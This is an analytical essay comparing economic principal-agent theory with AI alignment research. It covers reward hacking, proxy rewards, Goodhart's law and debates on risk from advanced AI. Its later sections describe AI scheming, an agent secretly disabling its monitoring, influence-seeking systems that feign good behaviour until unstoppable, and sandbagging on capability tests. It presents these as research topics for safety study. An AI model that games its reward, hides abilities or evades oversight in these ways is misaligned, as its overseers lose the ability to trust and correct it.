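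George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy gave another example in 1994. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The bonus draws effort away from honesty and also rewards dishonesty, which raises the number of repairs. Baker wrote about distorted measures of this kind in 1992 and 2002, and the garage is a convenient example for working through his analysis of an agent who doesn't mind risk.

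Let *a*₁ be a mechanic's effort on repairs and *a*₂ the effort on honest diagnosis, where a negative *a*₂ means effort spent misleading customers. The value to the garage is *f*·*a* = *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, which the owner can't measure. The owner can measure *g*·*a*, and pays a fixed salary plus *b* times that measure. Effort costs the mechanic |*a*|²/2, where |*a*|² is *a*₁² + *a*₂². The mechanic therefore maximises

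$$b\,(g\cdot a) - \tfrac{1}{2}|a|^2.$$

A small increase in *a*₁ earns the mechanic *bg*₁ per unit and costs *a*₁ per unit, so the mechanic raises *a*₁ until it equals *bg*₁. The same holds for *a*₂, which gives *a* = *bg*. The owner can use the bonus to raise or lower effort, but the measure determines how the mechanic splits that effort between *a*₁ and *a*₂.

The surplus is the value of the work minus the cost of the effort. The salary only divides it between the two parties. Substituting *a* = *bg* gives

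$$S(b) = b\,(f\cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2|g|^2,$$

which is largest at *b* = *f*·*g*/|*g*|². The surplus is then

$$S = \frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{2|g|^2} = \cos^2\theta \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}|f|^2,$$

where θ is the angle between *f* and *g*. An owner who could see everything would ask for *a* = *f* and get a surplus of |*f*|²/2, so the best bonus achieves a fraction cos²θ of the ideal. The length of *g* drops out, because an owner can offset a measure that counts everything double by halving the bonus.

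Suppose repairs and honesty are equally valuable, so *f* = (1, 1). Each unit of repair work raises the count of repairs by 1, and each unit of honesty lowers it by ½, so *g* = (1, −½). The angle between *f* and *g* is about 72 degrees.

| Bonus *b* | Effort on repairs | Effort on honesty | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
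| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The best bonus is 0.4, and it achieves only a tenth of the ideal surplus. Any bonus above 0.8 leaves the owner and the mechanic jointly worse off than a flat salary would. The measure and the bonus scheme are the same in every row, so the owner loses money at *b* = 1 because the bonus is too large for such a mediocre measure.

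### Reward hacking enters AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists reward hacking as one of five research problems for machine learning. In its running example, an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing messes might close its eyes. The paper traces such failures to several causes, including goals that the agent can only partly observe, learned reward functions that give pathologically high values to some inputs, and agents that tamper with the hardware that computes their reward. The closest human equivalent to this tampering is an employee who falsifies the accounts.

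"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists Goodhart's law, which it credits to economists, among the causes of reward hacking. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the paper's example, a designer notices that a cleaning robot normally uses bleach in proportion to how much it cleans, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain.

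In Baker's notation, let *a*₁ be cleaning and *a*₂ pouring bleach away, so the goal is *f* = (1, 0) and the measure is *g* = (1, 1). As long as nobody pours bleach away, the measure tracks the goal perfectly, so the designer could not have seen the problem in the data. But the angle between *f* and *g* is 45 degrees, and an agent paid by the measure will put half its effort into pouring. A correlation in past behaviour is no evidence about actions that nobody has yet had a reason to take.

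As one remedy, Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, for instance by averaging them. In the economic model, this works if the garage can also survey customers about honesty, which gives it a second measure, *h* = (0, 1). Paying 1 for each unit of *g* and 1.5 for each unit of *h* gives the mechanic exactly the right incentives, since *g* + 1.5*h* = *f*. Even a plain average of the two measures, with the best bonus, achieves 90 per cent of the ideal surplus. Adding measures with the same distortion as *g* would not help.

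"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that "less prior work exists" on wrong objectives than on problems in the learning process. This was a fair description of machine learning, but Kerr's article was already 41 years old. The researchers had looked at some economics. They cite Goodhart, as well as several econometricians on how to estimate a model without specifying all of it, but not Kerr, Holmström and Milgrom, or Baker. The paper sets out a problem and proves no theorem, so at most it rediscovered Kerr's general observation, which it partly credits to economics by citing Goodhart.

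### A proxy that leaves something out

The first of the later theorems comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's model, the world has *L* attributes, all of which matter to a human, but the robot's proxy reward depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can eventually raise one attribute only by lowering another.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources towards those two, the total rises to 20, with all four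 at 5, then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being at zero.

The damage stops there because the attributes are squared, so making one negative would use up resources again. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, and in that case utility may fall without limit. For example, if the attributes *x* and *y* must add up to no more than 0 and the human's utility is −*e*^−*x* − *e*^−*y*, then utility is −2 when both are 0. When a robot that cares only about *x* moves them to 3 and −3, utility drops to about −20, and it keeps falling as the robot raises *x* further.

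The theorem covers any continuous proxy that omits some attribute and rises with each attribute it includes. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimisation of every such proxy to eventually push utility down to any level *u* or below, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is closed and bounded. Loosely, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns on each attribute, along with some conditions on how the attributes combine, are enough to meet this condition.

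This is close to Holmström and Milgrom's teacher, whose test preparation takes time from everything else. The resource limit plays the same role as the teacher's limited time. But a school can weaken the teacher's bonus, and the robot's designer has no equivalent, because the robot has no effort to save and will optimise half the reward as thoroughly as the whole. The unbounded loss, the exact condition for it and the remedies are new.

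The simplest remedy is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Nobody knows how to build such a robot when the list of omitted attributes is long and unknown. Another remedy is for the human to keep changing the proxy, always rewarding the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the gain in utility per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement start with sensitivities of 0.5, against 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy is right until all four attributes reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility rises if the human updates the proxy often enough and the robot wastes nothing. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The human can reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies and always rewarding the most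 and least sensitive attributes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this a principal-agent problem, and they cite Kerr and several economists and lawyers on incomplete contracts, but not Holmström and Milgrom, or Baker. Hadfield-Menell, at least, already knew Holmström and Milgrom's result, because he had summarised it two years before the paper appeared at a conference in 2020. The paper is therefore a new theorem on a partly credited idea, although its reference list alone might suggest a rediscovery of multitask theory.

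### Proxies that could never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe. They call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, makes one go up and the other go down:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected discounted totals of the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

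Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are possible. Suppose a household robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is safe if the robot's choices are deterministic. If the robot can also randomize, this proxy is hackable too, because it ranks a 50% chance of cleaning the attic above a certainty of cleaning the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

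The main theorem generalises this failure. If the robot can choose any probabilities for its actions, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds even among policies that already score well on the proxy, and even among policies that are nearly deterministic. But if the list of policies is finite, a safe and imperfect proxy always exists.

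The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is linear in its discounted visit counts. It is the sum, over states and actions, of the reward times the discounted number of visits, just as the value of the mechanic's work is *f*·*a*. If the mechanic does one more unit of repairs and two fewer units of honest diagnosis, the measure rises by 2 and the value falls by 1. Some change like this exists whenever *f* and *g* point in different directions, so the proof takes one line in Baker's model. The harder, new step was to show that a policy's visit counts can be varied as freely as the mechanic's actions. Skalse and colleagues proved that small changes in the probabilities of actions can move the visit counts in every direction the environment permits. The number of such directions equals the number of quantities an observer can learn from a noisy agent's choices.

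Baker's formula better shows how much a flaw in a measure matters. A measure 10 degrees away from the goal is hackable, but with the best bonus it loses only 3 per cent of the ideal surplus. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability far from guarantees hacking. Training may never find a policy that would harm the true reward. They also cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

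"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" claims in its abstract to give "the first formal definition" of reward hacking, and its related-work section names Pan's paper as the first peer-reviewed work to focus specifically on it. Both claims are plausible for reinforcement learning. But the paper's opening examples extend beyond that field and include universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. It cites Goodhart, but none of the economists who had modelled such behaviour mathematically.

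### The angle between two rewards

A year later, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) came much closer to Baker. It measures the quality of a proxy by its angle from the true reward, after removing the parts of each reward that don't affect how it ranks policies. An angle of zero means the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

They then train agents with increasing amounts of optimisation pressure. In one method the agent maximises reward plus α times the entropy of its choices, as in the models of noisy choice discussed earlier, and a smaller α means more pressure. The mechanic's bonus works in almost the same way. Dividing the mechanic's objective by *b* leaves the best choice unchanged and gives

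$$g\cdot a - \frac{1}{2b}|a|^2.$$

A larger bonus is therefore equivalent to a smaller penalty on effort, and 1/*b* weights effort just as α weights entropy.

The two models differ in why too much pressure does harm. In the garage model, the harm comes from the cost of effort, which grows with the square of the bonus. Without that cost, the value of the work is *b*(*f*·*g*), which keeps rising with the bonus if the angle is below 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues count only the true reward and subtract no cost of effort, so their agent would also keep improving in a space without boundaries. It stops improving because probabilities cannot go above 1 or below 0.

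Suppose an agent independently takes one action with probability *x* and another with probability *y*. The true reward is *x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* − *y*/2, so the vectors are the same as in the garage example. Training starts at *x* = *y* = ½, with a true reward of 1, and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. When *x* reaches 1, *y* has fallen to ¼ and the true reward has risen to 1.25. Since *x* can go no higher, training can then raise the proxy only by reducing *y*, and the true reward falls back to 1 as *y* goes to zero. Each boundary that training meets turns it further from the direction of the proxy, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

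This picture gives a rule for when to stop training. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward might fall once θ + φ exceeds 90 degrees. A designer can check this by testing whether the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, θ is 72 degrees and the second leg is at 63 degrees to the proxy, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true reward is highest. If the designer knew the true reward was within 26 degrees of the proxy, training could safely continue to the end.

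The researchers measured how often such falls occur by running training on randomly generated grids, trees and other small environments, with pairs of random reward functions. In 19.3 per cent of the runs, the true reward rose and then fell. Stopping by the rule prevented every fall, but it also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. People don't choose proxies at random, so these percentages are little help in estimating how often a designer's own proxy would fail. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, and setting that limit too low may be as bad as never stopping.

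The paper cites Goodhart's original work and a 2023 economics journal article by Christopher Hennessy and Goodhart about agents who respond to being judged by a machine-learning model. It does not cite Baker, Kerr, or Holmström and Milgrom. It also does not reprove Baker's theorem, since it assumes limited probabilities where Baker assumes costly effort, and neither the stopping rule nor cos²θ implies the other. By the standards used here, this is a similar idea with different assumptions and a different result. The angle was probably bound to appear in both, since anyone who writes the goal and the measure as linear functions will end up comparing two directions.

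Joar Skalse co-wrote both the 2022 and 2023 papers, so their missing citations are also not independent evidence of what alignment researchers read. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) relates that field to the economists' idea of revealed preference, so he was not entirely cut off from economics.

### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, set out to bring economic results into alignment research. They start from the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly, but economists and lawyers have long accepted that people can almost never write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for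 $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match each reason for gaps in contracts with a reason for errors in reward functions. Contract drafters cannot foresee every contingency, and reward designers overlook side effects. Drafting is expensive, and so is engineering. Courts cannot verify some facts, and nobody knows how to make a machine learn some goals. Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, and designers may plan to revise a reward for the same reason. Misspecified rewards are therefore "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and researchers should look for the best incomplete reward instead of treating each error as an accident.

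They also acknowledge the difference LaCroix stresses, which is that software gets its aims from a designer. But once training starts with an imperfect reward, the machine and the human may each gain at the other's expense, so economic models of conflict become relevant again.

Several of the lessons they draw come from particular economic results:

| Economic result | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|
| If a contract must have gaps, give ownership to whoever's unwritten decisions matter most. Sometimes that means selling the firm to the agent. | Reward a photo-tagging system for wider results too, such as advertising revenue and bad publicity, so that it has a stake in values its narrow reward omits. |
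| Weaken the bonus on a measurable task if it distorts work on an unmeasurable one. | Reward a self-driving car less for speed, so that weak signals about cooperating with other drivers still count. |
| An agent has less reason to gather information if the principal knows enough to overrule it. | When designing human oversight, consider what the machine believes the human knows. |
| Employers can learn about ability from a qualification that less able workers find costlier to get. | A machine's willingness to ask for human input may reveal how well aligned it is, since being overruled costs a misaligned machine more. |

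In Baker's model, selling the garage to the mechanic replaces *g* with *f* and sets the bonus to 1, which gives the ideal result. A smaller bonus helps the garage because the mechanic weighs the bonus against effort. If speed were the car's only reward, halving that reward would change nothing, so the lesson about using a smaller weight applies only when the designer is balancing one reward against another or against a penalty such as entropy.

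"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" takes its main proposal from legal scholars, who had made a similar point to economists, that a contract works despite its gaps because institutions outside it fill them in. Amodei and colleagues had described a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later knocks over a vase in its path, because its reward didn't account for vases. A person whose contract also left out vases would walk around it. The worker knows that a court, an employer or other people would hold the breakage against them, and would probably feel ashamed of it.

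Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need similar outside support. They want machines that can predict what a community would judge to be wrong in the circumstances and count that against an action. They consider writing a community's values into the machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. The boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, in which case nobody would care about the vase, or the vase might be sacred to the patients. They admit that fines and lost business are hard to apply to a machine, and propose something closer to guilt, a loss that the machine assigns to its own action when it predicts disapproval.

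The later theorems raise a problem for this proposal. A machine's prediction of disapproval is another learned measure, and by Skalse's theorem it would be hackable unless it led the machine to rank every policy correctly. People also look for loopholes in the law, but courts can reinterpret a rule after someone has exploited it, which makes the law more like the changing proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model than like a fixed prediction. The 2018 paper offers a research programme and contains no theorem or experiment of its own, so its value depends on what others do with it. It is an unambiguous example of borrowing because it names its sources throughout, including Holmström and Milgrom and the 1994 paper on the garage.

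### Work since 2024

More recent definitions of reward hacking have moved towards the economists' comparison with no incentives. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed one in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The designer chooses a base policy, such as typical human driving, and the proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. The bleach example fits the first condition because the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about actions that the base policy never takes. The garage with a bonus of 1 fits the second, with the flat salary as the base. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, noting that it is less strict than Skalse's, and proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable under it.

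*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small error in the proxy reward can be disastrous. In one example, an agent can wait at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or go on to the terminal goal. The true reward for waiting is −1 per step. The terminal goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent then spends a very long time in a state that earns nothing. Suppose the proxy mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of *M*/20. Because of the long delay, going for the terminal goal then yields a lower average proxy reward than waiting, so the agent waits forever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step. In Baker's model the loss grows smoothly with the angle, whereas an agent choosing among policies can jump from the best one to a terrible one when the proxy changes slightly.

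Reward hacking has become a practical concern in training language models. Leo Gao and colleagues trained models against a learned reward that imitated a "gold standard" reward. Karwowski and colleagues report that the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and that it fell less sharply when the learned reward came from a larger model or one trained on more data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) addresses the problem through the model's internal representations. Its references include Karwowski's theorem paper and a 2025 paper on misalignment that emerged from reward hacking in production training.

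The economics literature has also begun to appear in these reference lists. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes reward specification as closely related to the principal-agent problem. It cites Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for the connection and Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper directly, which none of the three theorem papers published between 2020 and 2023 did.

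## Does agency theory predict modest losses from advanced AI?

A garage owner who pays staff by a bad measure of their work can limit the damage by going back to a flat salary, but nobody knows whether people could limit the damage from advanced AI as easily. The longest argument between economists and alignment researchers on this question began in 2019, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, told the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the economics of delegation did not support his fears.

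### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described two ways AI could go badly wrong without a sudden takeover. In one, machine learning makes people much better at achieving goals they can measure quickly, such as fewer reported crimes, but hardly better at achieving the underlying goals, such as less crime. Companies, police forces and legislatures all do well by their own measures. People get richer for a while, but human reasoning gradually loses its influence over where society is heading.

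In the other scenario, training produces systems that seek influence. They score well in training because good scores help them gain influence, and testing them for good behaviour only teaches them to seem well behaved. They may do useful work for years and then stop cooperating during a war or natural disaster, when humans could not recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano compared the early stages to principal-agent problems in human institutions.

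Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treated Christiano's whole scenario as an agency problem and expected the losses from delegation to grow roughly in proportion to its value. In the owner and manager example, multiplying every sum by ten raises the rent from 10 to 100 and the owner's share from 60 to 600. Christiano's scenario requires the losses to outgrow the gains until people are worse off than before, and Hanson knew of nothing in the agency literature to support that.

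Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate easily, but Hanson's list of them does not include greater intelligence. The usual models assume perfectly rational agents, whom he equated with infinitely smart ones, and typically yield modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to run the kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable advisers. He therefore placed the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is different.

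### What the models hold fixed

In these models, a rational agent picks the best action from a given list. The manager can work or idle, and already chooses perfectly between the two, so the models can't represent a smarter manager who might think of an action that isn't on the list.

Suppose the manager could abandon the project and sell the firm's customer list to a rival, gaining 50 and costing the owner 200. With a bonus of 25, working is worth only 10 to the manager, so the manager sells the list. An owner who anticipated the sale would raise the bonus to 75, which would make working worth 50 as well and still leave the owner with 20. An owner who did not anticipate it would lose 200, even though the manager is equally rational in both cases.

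In most agency models, the principal knows everything the agent might do and can refuse to hire the agent. These assumptions mean that delegation cannot leave the principal worse off on average than having no agent, however clever the agent is.

Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, used real child rulers to challenge a different assumption. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, ruled for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. Economists mostly study delegation in places where strong institutions punish gross betrayal. Armstrong argued that Hanson's conclusion depends entirely on whether institutions or rivals can restrain powerful AI in the same way.

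One reader objected that Armstrong had picked only rulers who fell. It would be more useful to compare how often advisers depose child rulers and adult ones. If the rates are similar, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not matter much. Nobody in the discussion produced those figures. Another comment under Armstrong's post, about rationality, said there may be no finding that smarter agents are worse because nobody has modelled the question.

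### The search for a weaker principal

Hanson had also written that economists had models in which a perfectly rational agent works for a boundedly rational principal, meaning one who reasons imperfectly, and that these models did not show huge added rents. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, asked him which models he meant. Both were commenting on Bergal (2019), *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*, which introduces an interview with Hanson and notes that he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

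Hanson replied with a link to a Google Scholar search for "principal agent". Dai answered that this was not a reference, and that the five review papers in Hanson's original post contained no such model either. Hanson then suggested adding "bounded rationality" to the search and linked to three works. Dai reported that in each, either only the agent was boundedly rational or the principal and agent were equally so.

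Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made a more thorough attempt in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They report that they searched extensively, spoke to several contract theorists, and found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In one of them, "Moral Hazard With Unawareness", either side can be the less rational one. The economist Takuro Yamashita agreed that such models are rare. Economists have had little reason to build them because they are usually more interested in how a capable firm exploits an individual's mistakes.

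Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his scenario required very high agency rents, and he said it did not. AI agents could earn ordinary rents, accumulate them, and later use the influence they had gained to do damage. Similarly, an employee might save up to buy a gun and shoot the employer, but economists would not count the shooting as part of the agency rent. So rents are too narrow a measure of what could go wrong. Agency theory might still help estimate how much AI agents could accumulate, which would be more if their tasks were hard to monitor and less if cheaply copied AIs competed with each other.

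They then considered accidents, in which an AI does something its owner never imagined. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It develops a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they exclude such accidents. Carlier and Davidson put a similar case to another economist, Daniel Garrett, who agreed.

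They doubted that economists would learn much by dropping the assumption that an employer knows every action a worker can take. In one existing model, the employer does not know that the worker can improve short-term results at the expense of later ones. The worker does so and the employer suffers, which is predictable from the set-up. The disagreement about AI accidents is over whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action, and a model of this kind cannot settle it because the modeller has to assume the answer.

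Agency models are also brittle, because a small change in assumptions can reverse a conclusion. For instance, the manager's savings determine whether there is any rent. Carlier and Davidson therefore did not expect a general answer to how large AI agents' rents would be.

They were less worried than Armstrong about enforcement. They argued that people would soon stop using AI agents if contracts with them could not be enforced, so the contracts must be enforceable wherever AI agents are in use. One reader doubted that people would notice in time. This doubt matters because Christiano's influence-seeking systems behave well until nobody can stop them. Another reader suggested that the "contract" is the set of motives that designers give an AI, which the AI would then uphold by itself. That would remove the need for courts only if the designers solved the alignment problem by giving the AI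 the motives they intended.

### Which points survive

The LessWrong moderator who selected the post for promotion praised it but complained that Carlier and Davidson had not described how they searched. Much of their case depends on their not finding papers, so readers had to trust their search.

Dai corrected a different claim in the original text, that agents *will* get some rents when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Dai cited a standard model in which both conditions hold but the agent gets no rent, because the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Carlier and Davidson then changed "will" to "could". The example of the manager with savings shows that Dai was right.

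Hanson also replied, and denied calling the literature strong evidence against high rents. He said he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is a special case. He added that thousands of critics have dismissed economic theory for resting on unproven assumptions, and that the same complaint would rule out any theory in any field. He also pointed out that ordinary principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If that mattered greatly, he argued, models that leave it out would fail to explain ordinary agency problems, and critics should build better ones.

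The complaint about wording is fair, although Hanson's post did offer the modest rents in existing models as a reason to doubt Christiano. The charge that the critique would dismiss any theory is weaker, because Carlier and Davidson objected mainly to the assumption that the principal knows everything the agent might do, not to unrealistic assumptions in general. That assumption settles the question in advance, since a model that excludes unforeseen actions cannot show that they are rare.

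Hanson was right that nobody in the exchange had produced a model in which a smarter agent leaves the principal worse off, other things being equal. But he never produced the models he had mentioned either, and the lack of a result is weak evidence when so few people have looked for one. He also argued that it was too early to work on the problem, but that argument is much weaker now that AI has advanced.

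The negative search result has held up fairly well. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) reviews earlier work on contracts in which one party is unaware of some possibilities. In most of that work, the principal is more aware than the agent. The exceptions it cites include two delegation models, from 2021 and 2024, and a 2020 procurement model in which a seller may know of design flaws that the buyer has missed.

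Their own model counts against the prediction that such work would yield only obvious conclusions. In the earlier example, hard work costs managers either 10 or 20. Suppose the owner has never imagined a cost above 10 and offers 10. Managers with a cost of 20 would have to refuse, so they have a reason to tell the owner about their higher cost. If the owner then raises the offer to 20, managers with a cost of 10 also gain.

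Now suppose the owner knows about both costs and offers 20, but has never imagined that a few managers have a cost of only 2. Those managers already keep 18, and no manager will mention them, because doing so could only lead the owner to offer less. Francetich and Schipper prove a version of each result for a buyer who can order different quantities at different prices. With more than three cost levels, they find that some lower-cost agents may prefer to stay silent in the first case too.

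So the principal hears only about agents who are worse than expected. Francetich and Schipper had weapons contractors and house builders in mind. But if ability works like a low cost, an AI that is more capable than its developers think has no reason to correct them.

### Scheming under older names

Alignment researchers say that an AI is scheming when it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They call scheming "covert subversion" when the AI is already acting against its principal and hiding it, and "deferred subversion" when the AI behaves well to win trust and autonomy that it can use later. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that both terms are unnecessary because covert subversion is moral hazard and deferred subversion is adverse selection.

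The older economics term "hidden action" fits covert subversion well. A coding agent that secretly switches off its own monitoring is doing something its principal does not see, as is a manager who idles unobserved.

The match for deferred subversion is looser. In the standard example of adverse selection, someone selling a used car hides the car's faults, and the harm occurs when the buyer pays. A deferred schemer hides its aims so that it can act on them later, and it may act openly once nobody can stop it. Hidden information explains why the developers trusted it, but the harm comes from the later action.

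The two categories also depend on when the contract begins, since they separate what the agent hides before then from what it does afterwards. Rauba and colleagues admit that "contract" is ill-defined here, and refer readers to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. They suggest that the contract begins when a lab deploys the model beyond its own security team, for instance to the public.

A model that feigns good behaviour during training so that its developers will leave its aims alone is a case of adverse selection if the contract begins at deployment, and of moral hazard if it begins with training. The model also differs from a used car, whose faults exist before the seller meets a buyer, because training helps to create the aims that the model then conceals.

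Agency rent also has no clear meaning for software, which usually earns no wage and cannot turn down the job. Carlier and Davidson suggested replacing wages with computing power, which an AI could use for its own purposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that incentive pay has no effect on artificial agents, which leaves human review and built-in limits on what they can do as controls. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats the effect of incentives as something to measure, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it.

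An early experiment suggests that such measurements are worth making. In 2023, S. Phelps and R. Ranson gave language models a simple online shopping task, and they described the results in a comment under Hanson's post. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives. An economist would expect a rational agent to adjust its behaviour when the researchers changed who knew what. GPT-3.5 did so more than GPT-4, which kept more rigidly to its earlier training.

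The mapping is a helpful translation, but it is not evidence of a rediscovery in the sense used here, because the two kinds of subversion are labels for behaviour, not theorems that economists could have proved first. Rauba and colleagues do not show that any particular theorem about moral hazard or adverse selection holds for language models. They leave open what the contracts would look like and how a principal could get agents to reveal their abilities. The older names do suggest different remedies, since better monitoring helps against hidden actions and better screening helps against hidden types.

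### When the principal knows less than the AI

Several recent models drop the assumption that the principal knows what the agent wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for AI and treats the AI's alignment and ability as jointly uncertain. It concludes that trusting an AI with every kind of problem requires nearly perfect alignment, but that delegating particular problems does not. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study the choice of which patients to treat when the AI involved is either completely aligned or completely misaligned. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) keeps the older pattern, in which the principal understands the world correctly and the agent may not.

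*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) presents the model most directly relevant to Hanson's challenge. The designer in this model knows neither what the AI wants nor what it can do. The AI can hide an ability by deliberately failing a test (sandbagging), but it cannot fake an ability it lacks.

In their sandbagging example, the right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the AI knows θ. The AI prefers the action θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. A more capable AI can reach higher actions. The human can only cap the action at some level *ā*, as with a spending limit, and may base the cap on the AI's test results. The human wants to minimize the average squared difference between the action and θ.

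The cap makes a difference only when θ is above *ā* − *b*, because the AI would otherwise stay below it. The average value of θ in those cases is halfway between *ā* − *b* and 1, and the best cap equals that average:

$$\bar a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + \bar a - b), \quad\text{so}\quad \bar a = 1 - b.$$

Suppose there are two equally likely AIs. The weaker one can reach 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1. The stronger one can reach 1 and has a bias of 0.4.

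| Rule | Average squared error with the weaker AI | Average squared error with the stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI and always choose 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Use the AI with no cap | 0.010 | 0.117 |
| Cap the weaker at 0.8 and the stronger at 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.075 |
| Cap both at 0.71 | 0.015 | 0.079 |

The human would like to use separate caps, but the stronger AI would then fail the test on purpose to get the looser one. The best available rule is a single cap of 0.71, and testing adds nothing. If the biases were reversed, the best caps would be 0.6 for the weaker AI and 0.9 for the stronger. The stronger AI would gain nothing by failing on purpose, so the human would do as well as if they knew everything. Bergemann and colleagues prove that both results hold for a continuous range of abilities, with testing useless if bias rises with ability and fully effective if it falls.

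Their formula for the human's loss also shows when Hanson's suspicion about smarter agents is correct. If the human knows the bias and can impose any cap, extra ability never hurts, because the human can always cap a stronger AI at a weaker one's level. Extra ability can hurt if there is no cap. For example, with a bias of 0.4, an AI that can reach 0.8 causes an average squared error of 0.088, and one that can reach 1 causes 0.117. Both are worse than ignoring the AI. The two AIs are equally rational and have the same goal, so the difference comes from ability alone.

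This is a small model of the kind Hanson asked for, and it supports Armstrong's point that modest losses depend on enforcement. Bergemann and colleagues stress that it is deliberately simple, with an AI that acts only once and knows θ exactly. They leave the case where the AI cannot tell whether it is facing a test or real use for later work.

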